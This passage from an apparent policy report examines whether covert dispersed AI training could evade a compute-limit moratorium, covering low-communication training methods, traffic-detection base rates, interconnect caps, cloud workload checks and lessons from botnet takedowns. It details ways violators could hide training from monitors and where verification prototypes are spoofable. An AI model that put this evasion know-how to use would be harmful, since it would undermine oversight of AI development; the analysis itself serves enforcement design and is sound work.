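The premise is much more plausible for a limit of 10^27 FLOP. A site at the floor would need 11 years to reach that limit, so anyone who wanted to reach it sooner would have to build a far more conspicuous site or link several together. Linking them would create the outside traffic that the argument from communication relies on. But a state that managed to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site could reach the limit in about 13 months without linking it to others.

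Better algorithms would also gradually weaken the assumption behind high limits. If the compute needed to train a given system keeps falling threefold each year, a system that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^26 about two years from now. A site at the detection floor could then train it in 13 months instead of 11 years.

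## Whether the data traffic of dispersed training can be recognised

The fourth premise of the argument from communication is that observers can tell the traffic between linked sites apart from innocent activity. This depends largely on how much data the sites exchange and how often.

### Why the machines exchange data

Developers speed up training by running several copies of a model at once, each on different data. At every step, each copy calculates how its weights should change, and the copies then average their changes. Without the averaging, the developer would end up with several different models, each trained on only a fraction of the data.

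In the simplest method, every exchange includes a number for every weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per number, each copy has to send

70 × 10^9 × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes (GB).

A link of 400 gigabits per second, typical of AI data centres, carries that much data in about 3 seconds. At 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), a common speed for a home connection, the same transfer takes about 3 hours. At that speed, a training run with 100,000 steps would need 35 years for the exchanges alone.

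Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, point out that the usual way of averaging makes this worse, because it moves roughly twice the volume over each participant's connection. They calculate that an exchange takes tens of minutes on a home connection even for a much smaller model. Ordinary training software also stops if one machine drops out, as often happens when the machines belong to different people. If developers still had to train this way, a dispersed run would be impractical as well as conspicuous.

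### How researchers reduced the traffic

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method that makes exchanges much rarer. It is called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy for many steps before contacting the others. If the copies start from shared weights θ, and the copy at site m has weights θ_m after H steps, the site reports the difference

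Δ_m = θ − θ_m.

The sites average these differences, use the result to update θ, and start again from the new shared weights. Exchanges between sites become rare, but as *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains, the chips within each site still communicate constantly over fast links.

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reported that training this way on eight groups of chips worked as well as conventional training, with 500 times less communication. In the example above, an exchange every 500 steps would cut the average delay per step at 100 Mbit/s from 3 hours to about 22 seconds. The models in these early experiments were small, with at most a billion weights.

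Later methods also spread out or shrink the exchanges. In a 2025 version of DiLoCo, the sites send one part of the model at a time while they keep training. A 2026 version lets the rest of the network continue when some machines fail. Other methods compress the updates, so that each site sends only the largest changes, in a coarse form, and saves the rest for later exchanges.

The largest public run to use these ideas produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. They exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold. That ratio appears to be relative to four-byte numbers, so each upload would be about 2 GB. Without compression, and with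 an exchange at every step, each participant would upload 144 GB per step at two bytes per number. The two measures together therefore reduced each participant's upload volume more than 2,000-fold.

Lidin and colleagues report that participants computed for 20 minutes in each round and then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging data. The 70-second average is hard to reconcile with the upload speed they assume, which is at most 110 Mbit/s, because uploading 2 GB at that speed would take over two minutes. Even if the exchange took several times longer than reported, the chips would have been busy most of the time.

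The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre and released in 2023. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Meta's model, and did slightly worse on some other tests. The comparison is loose because the models' training data differed.

Avraham and colleagues used much weaker equipment. They trained their model, Pluralis-8B, for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards and ordinary internet connections. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. For a given amount of computing power, the run processed data at 63 per cent of the rate of a conventional H100 cluster. The table compares these runs with INTELLECT-1, the earlier model trained by many contributors.

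| Run | Weights | Participating machines or sites | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | up to 14 at once | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | up to 20 at once | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 over the whole run | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The last column estimates compute using the standard approximation of six operations per weight per token. Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind in both compute and model size, although Epoch AI's earlier figure for such models, up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, is slightly higher than Covenant-72B's. On either figure, no public run has yet reached the strictest proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, but the largest have come within a factor of about two.

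### Watching or slowing the internet

Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, used results like these to estimate what a violator could do over the public internet. He found that the traffic between sites can now be small enough to pass as ordinary internet use. Most internet users now encrypt their traffic, so observers would have to judge the traffic between sites by its volume and route rather than its content.

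He rates traffic monitoring by internet companies as having "very low" effectiveness against both states and private groups. It would also impose a moderate burden on everyone else, and he advises against it. He says more research is needed to establish whether training can be detected from traffic at all, but he thinks violators have the advantage. This contradicts the fourth premise, at least for the open internet. The finding also runs against MIRI's interest, since its proposed agreement would be easier to enforce if the traffic were recognisable. Bias in MIRI's favour is therefore a less likely explanation for the finding, although the finding does support Rahman's case for stricter registration.

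Governments could instead limit the speed of internet connections. In Rahman's simulations, the hardware for a dispersed run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $31 million if each site has a 100 Mbit/s connection. The cost rises to $119 million at 30 Mbit/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. He therefore rates speed caps as highly effective against private groups, but low against states, which could presumably exempt their own lines.

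However, the caps would place an "extreme" burden on the public, since they would have to be far below 310 Mbit/s, the average download speed of an American home. Rahman also doubts that governments could enforce them, because there are too many internet customers to audit and anyone who can afford the chips can easily afford a faster connection. The high rating therefore applies only if people obey the caps, which he does not expect. He recommends other measures, including chip registers and whistleblower programmes.

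Reducing traffic also has drawbacks for the violator. Copies that train separately for a long time may improve in different ways, and averaging them can produce a worse model than any of them. Rahman compares this to two walkers descending into neighbouring valleys, whose average position is on the hill between them. The loss in quality grows with the number of copies and shrinks with the size of the model. He estimates that a run of 10^25 FLOP over 100 Mbit/s connections costs about three times as much as the same run at one site. The extra chips needed give enforcers more purchases to trace, even if they never recognise the traffic.

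### How uncertain the estimates are

Covenant-72B, the largest run Rahman could use to check his simulator, used about a hundredth of the compute of the largest runs he considers feasible. He based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times larger and to as many as 250 times more copies.

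Estimates for runs that divide a single model among several sites are especially sensitive to their assumptions. More cautious assumptions about the data lost in compression reduce the estimated useful compute from a network of 2,000 sites by 49 per cent. Rahman is also unsure how well existing formulas predict the quality of very large models, and says the error could be in either direction.

He makes three other assumptions that favour the violator: that they have enough good training data, that they are willing to keep the operation going for about two years, and that all sites finish each round together. He argues that even six months would be enough to exceed the relevant limits, and that developers already have ways to cope with slow or broken machines.

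Rahman considers it well established that dispersed training can exceed existing and proposed limits, but says the exact figures are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use only about twice as much compute as Covenant-72B, so it requires little extrapolation. The looser proposed limit of 10^27 FLOP is about 2,000 times Covenant-72B's compute and ten times that of the largest run in his main results. His work is therefore much weaker evidence that violators could cross that limit over ordinary connections.

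### The memory rule

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues requires registration of clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed. Chips also need memory to hold the model, and some have much more memory than others of the same speed. An owner can therefore stay below the registration threshold and still have enough memory for a fairly large model. In dispersed training, a site that can hold a whole copy of the model needs to contact the others only occasionally. If the model is too big for one site, several sites have to pass intermediate results back and forth throughout training.

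Rahman proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory built into AI chips), which is the amount in sixteen H100s. The rule would reduce the largest model that an unregistered site could train from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion. Violators would have to either train a smaller model past the point where more compute helps much, or divide a larger one among more sites.

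Estimates of what this would cost violators differ. MIRI's April 2026 summary gave a figure of nearly double the normal cost, whereas Rahman's full paper in May gave an increase of about 50 per cent for a model of 10^25 FLOP. The figures may refer to runs of different sizes, but neither text includes an explanation for the difference.

Rahman rates the rule as moderately effective against both states and private groups, with little burden on others. Workstations with four to eight chips and common AI servers with 640 GB of memory would remain exempt. He does not claim that the rule would make dispersed training impossible, and it would not make the traffic easier to recognise.

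### Searching 1.5 billion connections

Even an excellent traffic test would struggle because covert sites would be so rare. The base rate is the share of all observed cases that are real violations. Suppose the world has 1.5 billion fixed internet connections, a round number assumed for this example, and 1,000 of them serve covert training sites. Suppose also that a test recognises 99 per cent of the covert sites and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the other connections. The results would be

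correct alarms = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

false alarms = 1,499,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 1.5 million.

Only about one alarm in 1,500 would be correct. If a violation involved ten sites, there would be about ten correct alarms and the same 1.5 million false ones.

Testing mobile connections as well would raise the number of false alarms to more than 10 million. *Measuring digital development* (2025), by the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, puts the number of 5G subscriptions at around 3 billion, a third of all mobile broadband subscriptions. This implies a total of about 9 billion mobile broadband subscriptions.

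The assumed accuracy is also generous. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to recognise training from sensor readings on the chips themselves, which are much more informative than internet traffic. Their program classified 98.2 per cent of all workloads correctly, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest ones, which they had disguised.

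Enforcers can improve the odds by searching fewer connections. The table shows the same test applied to shorter lists, assuming all 1,000 covert sites remain on them.

| Connections tested | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 990 | 1.5 million | 0.07 per cent |
| 15 million | 990 | 15,000 | 6 per cent |
| 100,000 | 990 | 99 | 91 per cent |

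Electricity records could shorten the list. They would quickly eliminate most homes, because 16 AI chips use about as much power as 16 ordinary homes, but they would eliminate far fewer businesses. Sales records could shorten the list further by identifying buyers of AI chips. But each filter may also remove some covert sites, such as one that has its own generator or one whose chips were bought through an intermediary.

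Repeating the test is of limited help, because a company that triggers a false alarm by copying its files to another office every night will probably trigger one next month too. Investigators would do better to add a different kind of evidence. For a flagged connection to have a 50% chance of belonging to a covert site, that evidence would have to be about 1,500 times as common at covert sites as at other flagged connections.

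They could also look for groups of connections that exchange data with one another at the same times, which is one way defenders look for botnets. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* warns that violators could probably obscure such patterns. Even if traffic records don't reveal a network, they make it much easier to trace once an inspector has found one site, because only the places that have communicated with that site need checking.

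Some of the alarms would also correctly identify training that is legal. The contributors to Pluralis-8B, for instance, used about a fortieth of the compute that the strictest proposal would forbid. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a RAND report, recommends that European governments prepare for distributed training. At the start of 2026, Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation, spread across clusters that are each too small to train the most advanced models. If governments follow this advice, data centres in different countries will routinely exchange updates. A moratorium would forbid the largest of these runs, but observers could not tell from the traffic alone which runs were permitted.

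### Limiting the links at declared sites

At declared data centres, inspectors already know where the chips are, so they can measure or restrict the data traffic between them. This can help inspectors tell whether the owner is using the chips for inference or prohibited training.

Inference needs much less communication than training, because copies of a model that answer different users don't need to share data, while copies in training have to exchange updates. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that conventional training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, would require each group of chips to exchange about 100 GB every second, and inference only about 1 megabyte (MB).

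One proposal is to cap the speed of the links between groups of chips, so that inference can continue but training becomes too slow to be worthwhile. In a test on two machines with two AI chips each, training produced an average of about 1 GB of traffic per second, 100,000 times as much as text inference, which produced about 10 KB. A cap of 1 MB per second would allow the inference but prevent the training from finishing in a reasonable time. Of the permitted uses, image generation came closest to the cap, with peaks of about 700 KB per second.

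Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tried DiLoCo with an exchange every 500 steps. This reduced total traffic from more than 10,000 GB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still caused bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, which their monitor detected. Their test did not include compression as strong as Covenant-72B's. A Covenant-72B participant who uploaded 2 GB roughly every 20 minutes would average about 1.6 MB per second, excluding downloads. That is only slightly above the cap, so a stricter cap may be necessary. Inspectors could impose a stricter cap fairly easily at a site that handles only text.

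The prototype has other weaknesses. Its monitoring software runs on the owner's machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" in that form. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the cap, so inspectors would have to allow exceptions. Owners could still train any model small enough to fit within one group of chips. Reinforcement learning weakens such limits because it is mostly inference, with relatively little updating of weights. The prototype was also tested on only four chips. Real data centres divide large models among dozens or hundreds, which may have to communicate more during inference than the test machines did.

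Inspectors can learn more by tapping the links to record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, including users' questions and the model's answers. They can then repeat some of the work on separate, trusted machines and check that the answers match, a method called output recomputation. If the recorded questions account for nearly all the computation that the chips could have done, little capacity remains for secret training. This method is harder to fool than a speed cap, but owners have to let someone record their customers' data, at least in encrypted or sealed form. The checks must also allow for small differences, because a model does not always give exactly the same answer to the same question.

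### Splitting a run among cloud accounts

A violator might rent chips and split the work among several cloud accounts so that each part looks too small to report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, compare this to splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid money-laundering checks.

One proposed check has two stages. Each cloud company first looks at a workload's total compute, its speed and the bandwidth between its machines. The company treats the workload as training if all three exceed set thresholds, and as possible training if only some do. The second stage combines a customer's suspicious workloads if they follow one another or exchange a lot of data. If the total is large enough, inspectors investigate.

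Seferis and Fist argue that disguise is of limited use against this check, because a violator who adds meaningless activity to a workload still cannot remove the computation that training requires. They also think that outside traffic would stand out even if violators reduced it a thousandfold, because a normal training run in a data centre exchanges no data with the outside world. Covenant-72B has since achieved a larger reduction, but its repeated 2 GB transfers should still be visible to a cloud company that knows what the machines are doing. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the check fails if the separate workloads can train while exchanging almost no data.

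False alarms matter less here than on the open internet because there are far fewer cases to examine. If cloud companies checked 10,000 large workloads and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, inspectors would have 100 to investigate. These figures are hypothetical. Seferis and Fist do not measure how often their method would make mistakes, but reason from what different workloads require.

It also assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the most advanced training, that these companies verify their customers' identities, and that they share reports with each other or a central body. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* agrees that data volumes and internet addresses might reveal a divided training run, but says this would be difficult unless cloud companies share information. It warned in 2025 that work on identity checks and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly.

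The method would be harder to apply under a strict compute limit. Seferis and Fist suggest examining workloads from 10^24 FLOP when the reporting limit is 10^26, to catch a run divided into as many as a hundred parts. To leave the same margin below a limit of 10^24, cloud companies would have to examine everything above 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in about a week. Many more companies can rent out that much hardware, and many more customers use it for ordinary work. The check would also miss violators who train on their own undeclared chips, since no cloud company would see the workload.

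## What malware defence shows about finding hidden networks

Security teams have been looking for hidden networks of infected computers for about twenty years. Their record is evidence on whether outsiders can recognise a secret network's traffic and act on it in time, as the last two premises of the argument from communication assume.

### How criminals control a botnet

A botnet is a network of computers that someone has infected with malicious software, or malware, and controls remotely without the owners' consent. The operator sends orders to the infected machines, or bots, through a channel called command and control. The bots might then send spam, guess passwords or flood a website with so much traffic that it stops working. A large botnet can contain millions of machines, according to *Zero Botnets*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, 2021).

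A botnet's operator needs a channel for sending commands, because infected machines that receive no common orders are just separate infections (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008, *BotMiner*). Early operators had their bots log in to a chat channel and wait. Many later switched to web traffic, which most networks allow. Both designs usually depend on a central server, so an operator can lose the botnet by losing that server. Some operators therefore built peer-to-peer botnets, in which the infected machines pass commands to one another. Defenders then have no single server to seize, but they can still observe traffic because each bot has to keep contacting its neighbours.

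### How defenders find one

The simplest way to find a botnet is to search for a signature defenders have already recorded, such as a piece of its code or the style of nickname its bots use in a chat channel. This misses new botnets with no recorded signature. Kepner and colleagues say that malware now varies so much that signatures cannot keep up.

Defenders can instead build a model of normal traffic and look for departures from it. In one example from Kepner and colleagues, about 75 machines at a time contacted about ten destinations in regular bursts, a pattern typical of bots reporting to their controllers. The researchers found this pattern in records that did not identify the machines, so investigators would need to restore identities only for the likely bots. Kepner and colleagues estimate that a thousand servers could process ten times North America's internet traffic, excluding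 video, which plays little part in botnets. Enforcers looking for covert training could not exclude large transfers so easily, because training sites may exchange gigabytes at a time.

A third method compares many machines at once. Bots run the same program, so they tend to do similar things at similar times, even if each one looks ordinary by itself. Kepner and colleagues consider this synchronized activity much better evidence than unusual traffic alone.

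Researchers also set up computers, known as honeypots, for malware to infect, then take the captured program apart to learn where it gets its commands. In 2026, Microsoft used AI tools to analyse two malware families, StealC and Amadey. It found that they relied on the same servers, although different criminals had developed them, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* (2026) reports.

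Once defenders know how the bots find their controllers, they can seize those servers or internet addresses and redirect the bots to machines the defenders control, which is called sinkholing. The bots remain infected but no longer receive commands from the operator.

Operators respond by changing their code, their servers and the way their bots communicate. Gu and colleagues accept that bots which imitate ordinary users can defeat any detector that relies on traffic, but they argue that such evasion makes bots less useful. A bot that sends one spam email a day, for example, is hard to catch but achieves little. Covert training involves a similar trade-off between secrecy and model quality.

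### Two detection studies

Gu and colleagues tested their program, BotMiner, on ten days of network traffic from a college at Georgia Tech in late 2007. One part recorded which machines communicated with which others, and grouped those with similar communication patterns. Another part recorded suspicious acts, such as scanning other computers or sending spam, and grouped the machines that did the same things. BotMiner then looked for machines that appeared together in both kinds of group.

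To measure detection, the researchers added recordings of eight botnets, one at a time, to a day of campus traffic. The program detected all eight and identified 372 of the 374 bots. It wrongly flagged between zero and nine of the several hundred campus machines active each day, about 0.5 per cent on average.

These results are less solid than they look. Five of the eight botnets had only four machines each, all controlled by the researchers. The other three supplied 354 of the 374 bots, but the recordings of those three lacked some of the attacks the program was supposed to detect. Gu and colleagues assumed, based partly on separate tests, that it would have detected them.

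For a moratorium, the larger problem is that BotMiner depends on bots doing something suspicious. When it sorted each day's campus traffic by communication alone, it produced between about 1,700 and 5,000 groups, all of them innocent as far as the researchers could tell. Checking which machines were also doing something suspicious cut the false groups to four or fewer a day. Gu and colleagues note that ordinary file-sharing software can communicate much like a botnet but differs in that it doesn't attack anyone. Covert training doesn't attack anyone either, so enforcers would have to replace the check for suspicious activity with other evidence, such as electricity use or chip purchases.

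They would also need to monitor more than one network. BotMiner ignores any suspicious group with only one machine, and the test placed every bot on the same campus. Covert training sites would probably be in different places and use different internet providers, possibly in different countries. Gu and colleagues suggest placing monitors around the internet to catch botnets whose members are spread out, but somebody would have to persuade the networks to share their records.

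*CoCoSpot* is closer to what enforcers would need, because it relies on communication alone. It uses features such as the lengths of successive messages, so it works even if the messages are encrypted. In a test on more than 87,000 command-and-control connections from over 20 botnets, it recognised more than 88 per cent, with a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent.

But the researchers developed the method with connections they already knew came from botnets. Their result is good evidence that a detector can recognise a familiar pattern in encrypted traffic, but much weaker evidence that it would recognise an unfamiliar one. Enforcers could collect examples of dispersed training traffic by running such training themselves, though a violator might use different software. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 1.5 million false alarms in a search of the world's fixed connections,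 as calculated earlier.

### Conficker

Defenders have had more success after obtaining a copy of the malware. Conficker, which spread from late 2008, infected 15 million computers at its peak by some estimates. The infected computers calculated a new list of domain names every day and checked them for orders, so the operator could reach them by registering just one of the names.

Researchers worked out how to predict the lists and began to register the names first. They initially paid for the names like any other customer, but CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009) explains that registering 500 a day would have cost thousands of dollars daily for as long as the botnet lasted. In January 2009, security companies and domain registrars formed the Conficker Working Group to share the task.

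On 4 March, investigators discovered a new version of Conficker. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) recounts that they took it apart and found that it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under 110 top-level domains (the endings of internet addresses, such as .com), starting on 1 April. That gave them four weeks to prepare. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, contacted the registries responsible for all 110. The effort eventually involved organisations in more than 100 countries, according to Network Computing's *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm*.

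The group prevented Conficker's author from gaining control of the botnet, and its members considered this their main achievement. They were less successful at cleaning the infected computers. Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker* reports that some members wished they had put more effort into this from the start, while others doubted that a complete clean-up was realistic. Members had to keep blocking domains to stop the botnet from re-emerging. The operators had also added peer-to-peer communication, and ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* records that the peer-to-peer network was still in place after May 2009.

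The defence was possible because defenders had a copy of the program, which revealed the operator's plans, and because the managers of a shared naming system were willing to help. Enforcers looking for covert training might have neither advantage. The violator has no reason to let the software leave its own machines, and sites that already know each other's addresses do not need to look up new domain names every day.

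### Emotet and Operation Endgame

Police have also taken over botnets from the inside. In January 2021, authorities in France, Germany, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Canada, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States together gained control of the several hundred servers behind Emotet. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) says that they redirected the infected machines to servers run by the police. Emotet's operators had been selling access to those machines to other criminals, who often used it to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Emotet's code changed each time it ran, which made it harder for antivirus software to recognise. But defenders had known about Emotet since 2014, when it was a simpler program for attacking bank accounts, so much of the delay in stopping it came after they had noticed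 it.

Since May 2024, an international campaign called Operation Endgame has targeted botnets and the malware services that support them. A year into the campaign, authorities took down more than 300 servers in one week and obtained arrest warrants for 20 people, according to Eurojust's *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025). In June 2026, they disabled another 326 servers and 142 domains belonging to StealC, Amadey and a third malware family, according to ITPro's *'This operation marked a shift in strategy'*.

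The latest phase took place in November 2026. Cybernews' *Europol disrupts Gootloader, two other major malware operations* lists the participants as Bulgaria, Canada, Denmark, Germany, Moldova, the Netherlands, Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. These countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains, and found about 6.4 million stolen logins. StealC was targeted again, only five months after the previous action against it, and lost 102 servers, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026).

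StealC's operators had moved partly to a "bulletproof" hosting company, which tolerates criminal customers. Network Security Magazine's *Operation Endgame Takes Down Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC Servers* adds that the authorities announced no arrests. Another malware family, DanaBot, had also resurfaced after an earlier phase of the operation, according to TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs*. Europol made the modest but realistic claim that the June action had "increased friction for cyber criminals".

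Peer-to-peer botnets can take even longer to deal with. On 31 August 2026, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania disabled Sality, which had given its operator access to up to a million machines. The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026) says Europol had supported work against it since 2017. Sality's machines contact one another directly, so its structure resembles dispersed training more than Conficker's or Emotet's does.

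Kepner and colleagues say that a takedown typically takes months to years, and that detection often comes months after an operator starts preparing. These delays matter because, by the earlier estimate, 120 H100s could exceed the strictest compute limit in 100 days.

### Similarities with covert training

Botnets and covert training networks both have to communicate, but covert training may be easier to detect. A bot can go days without contact and still carry out its next command, whereas training sites must exchange updates often enough to keep their copies of the model from diverging, and each update contains far more data than a short command. Comparing records from several sites may help to expose either kind of network, although violators could probably obscure the patterns.

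One captured machine can lead to others in either case. Researchers have joined peer-to-peer botnets by deliberately running the malware, and then watched which machines it contacted. As mentioned earlier, a training site might likewise lead inspectors to its partners, unless the violator had disguised the connections. If enforcers have an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each site, their chance of finding at least one of n sites is

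1 − 0.95^n.

If enforcers have an independent 5 per cent chance of finding each site, their chance of finding at least one is 40 per cent for ten sites and 95 per cent for sixty. Rules that force violators to use more sites therefore help enforcers even if each site remains hard to find. These figures are too optimistic if the sites share a good hiding method, because enforcers who miss one will then probably miss the rest.

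Finding one site is not enough to stop the project. In *Zero Botnets* (2018), Healey and Knake quote an expert's warning that operators can easily regain control of a botnet if defenders leave part of it standing. Covert training has a further advantage, because a site that is cut off may still hold a complete copy of the model as of the last exchange, whereas a bot cut off from its operator does nothing useful. Enforcers would have to secure every such site at about the same time, before anyone could copy the weights elsewhere.

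### Owners, victims and samples

The computers in a botnet belong to its victims, who have no reason to hide them. During the June 2026 action, Microsoft identified over 18,000 infected computers, cut off the criminals' control over them and began working with telecommunications companies to protect the owners. Finland has its internet providers notify the owners of infected machines and disconnect the machines if necessary. Healey and Knake report that it has one of the lowest infection rates among developed countries.

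But owners are not always eager to help. Healey and Knake say that many hardly notice an infection, because botnets mostly harm third parties. Internet providers may not want to pay for notifying customers, and privacy law can prevent them from telling outsiders who the customers are. An indifferent owner is nevertheless easier to deal with than a violator who owns the machines, knows what they are being used for and may face punishment if inspectors get in.

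Botnets also draw complaints from their victims. In a typical takedown, according to Kepner and colleagues, investigators first identify the systems under attack and then use them to find the bots. A covert training run may harm nobody until the model is finished, so enforcers would have to find it without such leads.

Samples of a violator's training software are harder to obtain than samples of malware. Criminals have to send malware to strangers' computers, where researchers can capture it, but a violator can keep its training software on its own machines. A honeypot would help only if the violator was looking for outside machines to use.

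In other respects, covert training is the easier target. A botnet operator can recruit almost any badly protected device. According to figures that Healey and Knake cite, the internet had about sixteen billion devices in 2018, and renting a botnet could cost as little as $60 a day. A violator needs specialised chips, which are scarcer and much more expensive. At the earlier price of $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents, 120 of them would cost nearly $4 million. StealC recovered within months of losing its servers, but a violator that lost its chips might find them very hard to replace, especially if enforcers controlled new production.

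### Who has a reason to search

Companies do much of the work against botnets because they or their customers suffer the damage. Microsoft alone had pursued more than a dozen takedowns by 2018. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *To Get to Zero Botnets, Don't Wait for Governments to Lead*, Knake argues that private companies can carry out most of the necessary steps, apart from arrests, without a government in charge.

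Companies do not always have a commercial motive to stop botnets. Those that protect websites from botnet attacks would have less business if the attacks stopped. Healey and Knake quote one executive who told a botnet's operator, "We just wanted the attacks to get smaller". They also say many internet providers do not regard fighting botnets as part of their business.

The incentives would be even weaker under a moratorium. A cloud company that turned away a suspicious customer would lose the sale, and it would suffer no immediate damage if it ignored its suspicions. AI companies that obeyed the ban might want to expose a rival that broke it, but they would have little access to the rival's machines. Governments would therefore have to pay for most of the search or require companies by law to do it. They could also give their inspectors powers that private security teams lack, such as the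 right to enter a building and examine its computers.

### How much failure each can tolerate

Malware defence can be worthwhile even if it often fails. Healey and Knake counted 23 complete or partial botnet takedowns in ten years, but the number of botnets kept growing. They found that the FBI's successes had not measurably reduced the number of infected devices or the harm done. Each takedown could still protect many people for a time.

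A low failure rate can also leave a serious problem. In 2017, fewer than 0.1 per cent of American systems were infected, yet the United States was among the top five sources of botnet attacks on websites in every quarter. Infections are so numerous worldwide that even a tiny fraction of them makes a powerful network.

For a moratorium, a single failure could be decisive if it produced a dangerous system. Suppose that enforcers stop 95 per cent of prohibited projects. If there are 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

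1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent.

Attempts to build hidden networks would be far rarer than malware attacks, since each one needs chips, money and skilled people, and a high chance of being caught would deter some violators. Failing to detect one would also matter less if the compute limit were set well below what a dangerous system needs.

### Governments that do not cooperate

According to Healey and Knake, bulletproof hosting companies tend to operate where the police are weak, officials are corrupt or the government is on bad terms with Western countries. In one case they describe, the Mirai botnet attacked the customers of Robert Coelho, an American executive. He traced its control server to a hosting company in Ukraine, but that company and the one protecting it from attacks both ignored his complaints. Coelho then approached five internet providers that carried the host's traffic. The first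 four did not help, but the fifth, TeliaSonera, cut off the control server, and the attacks shrank to a size his company could handle.

One cooperative company was enough in that case because the operator's orders had to cross that company's network. Foreign companies have no such opportunity when a government keeps a training network on its own lines. Governments may also be the offenders. Healey and Knake say that China, Russia and Iran have all used botnets for political purposes.

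Cooperation can be much wider when a botnet threatens almost everyone, as Conficker did. Defenders persuaded registries around the world to block domain names, which was cheap and required no country to give up anything it wanted. A moratorium would require more of governments, because some may see covert training as a military or commercial advantage.

### What enforcers could adopt

Malware defenders do not expect one method to work for long. When changing code defeated signatures, they began looking for patterns of behaviour, and malware operators then varied those too. Enforcers looking for covert training should expect the same, and would need to revise their methods as violators learned what gave them away. They would have fewer failures to learn from than malware defenders do, and would learn nothing from runs they never detected.

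They could also combine several weak kinds of evidence, as BotMiner does. Kepner and colleagues point out that the acceptable number of false alarms depends on the response. Defenders can tolerate many if the response is harmless, but need to be much more certain before doing anything disruptive. For example, an unusual pattern of traffic might justify checking a company's electricity records, but a forced inspection or a public accusation against another state would require much stronger evidence.

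Kepner and colleagues conclude that it is technically feasible to monitor enough of the internet to find botnets early, using anonymised records from cooperating observatories. Some of their evidence comes from commercial systems whose methods are secret, so outsiders cannot easily check it. They acknowledge that the monitoring could raise concerns about privacy and government surveillance, but their technical analysis does not try to resolve them. Enforcers of a moratorium would face the same objections, and would find them harder to answer unless someone shows that covert training can be recognised from internet traffic.

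Both *Zero Botnets* reports call for more international cooperation. Knake helped write both, so they are not fully independent. Healey and Knake propose holding states responsible for harm that botnets on their territory cause abroad. Other countries would help governments that lack the means to act, and put pressure on those that tolerate or use botnets. If a government still refused to respond, another state might shut down a control server in that government's territory as a last resort, although the government could regard this as a hostile act.

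Healey and Knake also observe that nobody works on botnet takedowns full-time. Companies and police forces assemble a team for each operation, drawing on the same small group of experts. They suggest a permanent organisation, which they think could carry out several takedowns a year on an annual budget of about $10 million. A moratorium would need a permanent body too, because if investigators had only 100 days to stop a covert run, they could not spend the first few months choosing a team.

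## What people, purchases and chips give away

Violators who can hide their data traffic still have to deal with employees, sellers and landlords, any of whom might talk to an inspector. Enforcers can improve their chances of catching them by rewarding informants, following payments, tracking chips and visiting suspicious sites at short notice.

### Why more sites mean more witnesses

A small team in one secure building could in principle run a secret training project, but dispersed training requires more chips, premises and technicians. Rahman concludes that the opportunities for discovery grow in proportion to the number of sites. They probably grow more slowly than that, since one technician can look after several nearby sites and a landlord may never learn what is in the room. Violators could instead buy fewer chips and train for longer, but investigators would then have more time to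 find them.

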